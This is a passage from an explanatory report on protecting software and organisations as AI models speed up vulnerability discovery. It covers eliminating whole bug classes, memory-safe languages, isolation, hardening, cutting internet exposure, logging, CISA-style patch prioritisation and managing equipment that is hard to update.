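Sashiko's instructions are specific to Linux, so most teams would do better with a general tool such as OpenCodeReview. It uses ordinary program logic to select files and match them to rules, and a model to analyse the code, according to InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026). *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) is a free, practical guide for maintainers, written on behalf of two open-source foundations.

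ISRG warns that automatic review of every change can be too expensive for open-source developers once the free allowance runs out. A team that can't pay for more should use the allowance on changes to logins, permissions and code that handles untrusted input. Team members can at least review the other changes with security in mind, which helped reviewers a great deal in an experiment by Braz and colleagues.

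## What protects software whose defects have not all been fixed?

No team can count on fixing every flaw before an attacker finds one, so software also needs protections that work when nobody knows where the flaws are. Some of these protections make a whole class of errors impossible, and others limit the damage an attacker can do after getting in.

### Fixing thousands of flaws with one function

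In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues that fixing flaws one at a time is a losing strategy. "Vulnpocalypse" here means a time when a new technique uncovers far more flaws than anyone expected. Teams that fix them one by one either fall behind or keep up only by dropping other work.

Gaynor once helped a team whose old web application was open to SQL injection in every database query. In this attack, a visitor types text into a form and the database treats part of it as a command. The team wrote one function that keeps visitors' text separate from the commands, and moved every query to it rather than checking each one. They also added an automatic check that rejects any code that reaches the database another way. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept programmers from adding new ones. The clinic's programmers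 did the same on a small scale when they moved their permission check into one shared function.

By Gaynor's count, this approach suits six of the ten most common causes of the known exploited vulnerabilities of 2025, including the top three. The old application was an unusually good case for it, since two kinds of flaw made up at least 90% of its vulnerabilities. An overwhelmed team may have to leave some known flaws unfixed for longer while it makes the larger change. Gaynor accepts this delay and recommends working in small steps that are each useful on their own.

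### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages apply the same idea to an entire program. In C and C++, the programmer must make sure the program reads and writes only the memory it should. In a language such as Rust, the compiler and automatic checks do most of this. If the clinic had written its booking server in Rust, a stranger who sent "hello" and 5,000 would normally cause an error instead of receiving a patient's password, even though the programmer forgot the comparison.

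The best measurements come from Android, Google's phone operating system. As its developers moved to memory-safe languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to Google (2024). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall just because other kinds of flaw became more common. In 2025 the share dropped below 20%.

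Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if Google had missed 99 more flaws in the Rust code, the rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

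Rust doesn't prevent logic errors, so Ana's missing permission check would be just as dangerous in Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks labelled "unsafe", which programmers use for tasks such as controlling hardware. In these blocks, programmers are responsible for some of the safety checks that the compiler normally does. The one flaw Google found was in unsafe code.

The main cost is the switch itself. Programmers have to learn the language, and nobody can quickly rewrite decades of C. Google concentrated on new code, and there Rust seems to save time. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ ones, and Google had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often. (Engineers may have chosen Rust for easier jobs, so the language may not deserve all the credit.)

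That strategy leaves a lot of old C code in use, and models now find flaws in it that are 15 or 20 years old. But models can also help translate that code, as ISRG points out, especially if the program has thorough tests to show that the new version behaves like the old one. ISRG considers it better to eliminate a class of bugs than to hope that a model finds them.

### Limiting what one flaw gives an attacker

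Isolation means dividing a system so that an attacker who takes over one part doesn't get the rest. Firefox's sandbox does this inside a single program, and an organisation can do it with its network. The clinic could allow its booking server to read only appointment times from the records database. An intruder who took over the server could then read the appointments but not the diagnoses.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, advises dividing the network to limit the damage when someone uses a zero-day to take over a device at its edge, such as a firewall (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). The article also advertises Google's security services and gives no figures for how much dividing the network helps.

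Isolation doesn't protect whatever the broken part holds. The missing length check would still leak passwords from the booking server's own memory. An attacker could also get through any connection the rules permit, and staff have to update those rules whenever a system changes.

Hardening makes a flaw difficult to exploit even within the part of the software that contains it. Android's memory manager, Scudo, surrounds some blocks of memory with regions that the program cannot access. If a program writes past the end of such a block, it crashes instead of silently changing other data. Scudo would have made Android's one Rust flaw impossible to exploit, but not every Android phone uses Scudo.

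Other kinds of hardening block common attack techniques, such as redirecting a program to code the attacker chooses. Xiao and colleagues recommend them, although in their study Mythos still got past the Windows kernel's protections in several cases. Vander Stoep writes that sandboxing and similar layers were essential but made programs slower and developers less productive.

### Removing what attackers can reach

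Attackers can't directly exploit a feature that isn't there or a service they can't reach. Suppose the clinic's server still answers the test message, although patients' phones stopped sending it years ago. Switching off that reply would remove the danger even if nobody knew about the missing check.

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from the country's cyber security agency, calls reducing exposure to the internet one of the most effective ways to cut the number of exploits aimed at an organisation. It gives priority to administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on December 1, telling organisations to remove everything from the internet that doesn't need to be there and to put many of the remaining systems behind a company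 login or a private connection (VPN).

The software for this costs little, but someone has to find out what the organisation runs and who depends on it. Patients still need to reach the booking page, so its flaws stay exposed. Remote-access products can have serious flaws of their own, as BeyondTrust's did.

### Logins and alarms

Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful, because the thief also needs a second proof of identity. The NCSC prefers passkeys, which replace the password with a secret key that the user can't type into a fake website. Neither helps against a flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in, and the zero-day in Google's May case let criminals skip the second proof. The main drawback is inconvenience. People lose their phones, and someone has to restore their access without letting in an impostor.

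Logging means recording what happens on a system, and detection means searching those records for signs of an intruder. Together they can expose an attack even if defenders don't know about the flaw it exploited, because the intruder usually does something unusual after getting in. For example, a firewall's own software has little reason to contact unknown computers on the internet. deSouza advises blocking such unnecessary connections and investigating every attempt.

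A recent test suggests that defenders may have only hours to stop an attack. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended practices and has no planted flaws. KBY Technologies reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, succeeded in all twelve attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median cost was $168. If an attack that fast set off an alarm at six in the evening and nobody checked until the next morning, the attack would already have finished.

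The test network was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The network also had no security team. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, so a good team might stop one, but watching a network around the clock is expensive, and a clinic would probably have to pay an outside firm to do it. NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to assume that someone will break in and to plan how they will respond and recover their data.

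### Which fixes should come first?

Organisations also have to install fixes, and there are too many to treat them all as urgent. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

CISA (2026) set new rules for US federal agencies in June, which let them postpone low-risk fixes so they can make dangerous ones faster. An agency asks four questions about each vulnerability:

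- Is it on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited?
- Can strangers reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding victims to exploiting the flaw?
- Does it give them full control of the software (or all the system's information), or only part?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for every combination of answers:

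| Strangers can reach it | Attack can be automated | Exploited, full control | Exploited, partial | Not listed, full control | Not listed, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days* | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | 3 days* | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 3 days* | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

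*The agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

The clinic isn't a federal agency, but it could use the same table. Strangers can reach its booking server, a simple program could attack every clinic that uses the software, and the flaw reveals part of the server's information. The clinic would have 14 days to install the fix. If CISA then added the flaw to its list, the clinic would have three days.

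None of the questions is about how important the system is, so a flaw could get the same deadline on the server that holds patients' records as on the screen in the waiting room. deSouza recommends also considering the system's importance, so the clinic should start with the records server.

These deadlines are maximums, and even three days is slow for an internet-facing system, which the NCSC now wants fixed within hours. In May it advised organisations that can't update everything to start with internet-facing systems and work inwards, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*.

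### When past attacks are a poor guide

CISA's table relies heavily on whether attackers have already exploited a vulnerability. This saves defenders a great deal of work, since attackers exploit less than 2% of vulnerabilities. But past exploitation reflects what attackers have found worth the effort so far, and models are making exploits much easier to develop.

Microsoft's forecasts have the same weakness. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos triggered all but one of the Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated low, but only five of the seven it had rated higher. If the model's eight full exploits were for eight different flaws, at least three were for flaws rated low. The numbers are small, but a low rating didn't mean that a flaw was hard for the model.

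However, Microsoft forecasts what attackers will do, while the study measured what a model can do. Attackers may have no interest in a flaw that is easy to exploit, and exploitation has so far risen more slowly than discovery. It therefore still makes sense to fix flaws known to be under attack first, but a lack of attacks is a weaker reason to delay fixing the others than it used to be.

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, has changed its rules so that providers must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP, 2026). This assumption moves a flaw up one row in CISA's table. A flaw that could have waited for the next major upgrade must be fixed within 60 days, and one that gives attackers full control must be fixed within three days instead of 14. This creates more urgent work, but providers can also comply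 by making the flaw unreachable from the internet. The rule becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March.

The table also rates each flaw separately, while deSouza warns that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. An intruder with a stolen password could take full control of an office computer through a flaw that requires an account, like the Windows ones in the study. Such a flaw might look unimportant if strangers can't reach the computer.

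Installing updates automatically avoids much of this guesswork. The NCSC recommends "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

### Equipment that is hard to update

Many machines can't be updated quickly even when a fix exists. A factory may stop its production line for maintenance only a few times a year. Often only the manufacturer can change a medical device's software, and a faulty update could hurt a patient. Xiao and colleagues expect such equipment to become more exposed as exploits become cheaper to build.

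Suppose the clinic's ultrasound machine runs an old version of Windows and no longer gets updates, and the clinic can't afford a new one this year. The clinic can put the machine on a separate network, let it send images to one server, and block all its other connections, including to the internet. deSouza recommends measures like these when an update isn't possible, along with a separate process for working with the manufacturer.

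The ultrasound machine still has all its flaws, and an intruder who takes over the image server might reach the machine from there. The clinic also loses the maker's remote support unless it opens a connection for each repair, and someone has to remember to close that connection afterward.

The NCSC is stricter about internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor. It tells organisations to plan to replace or remove them, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. It expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the level shown in the Zero Energy test. A hospital or factory could easily need longer than that to budget for, test and install new equipment. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, likewise warns that "the timeline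 is not years, it is months".

Households rarely have anyone to manage these risks. The owner of a security camera can turn on automatic updates and connect the camera to the router's guest network, which usually stops it from reaching the family's computers. Once the manufacturer stops publishing updates, the safest choice is to disconnect the camera from the internet. But many cameras are useless without a connection, so their owners will probably leave them online.
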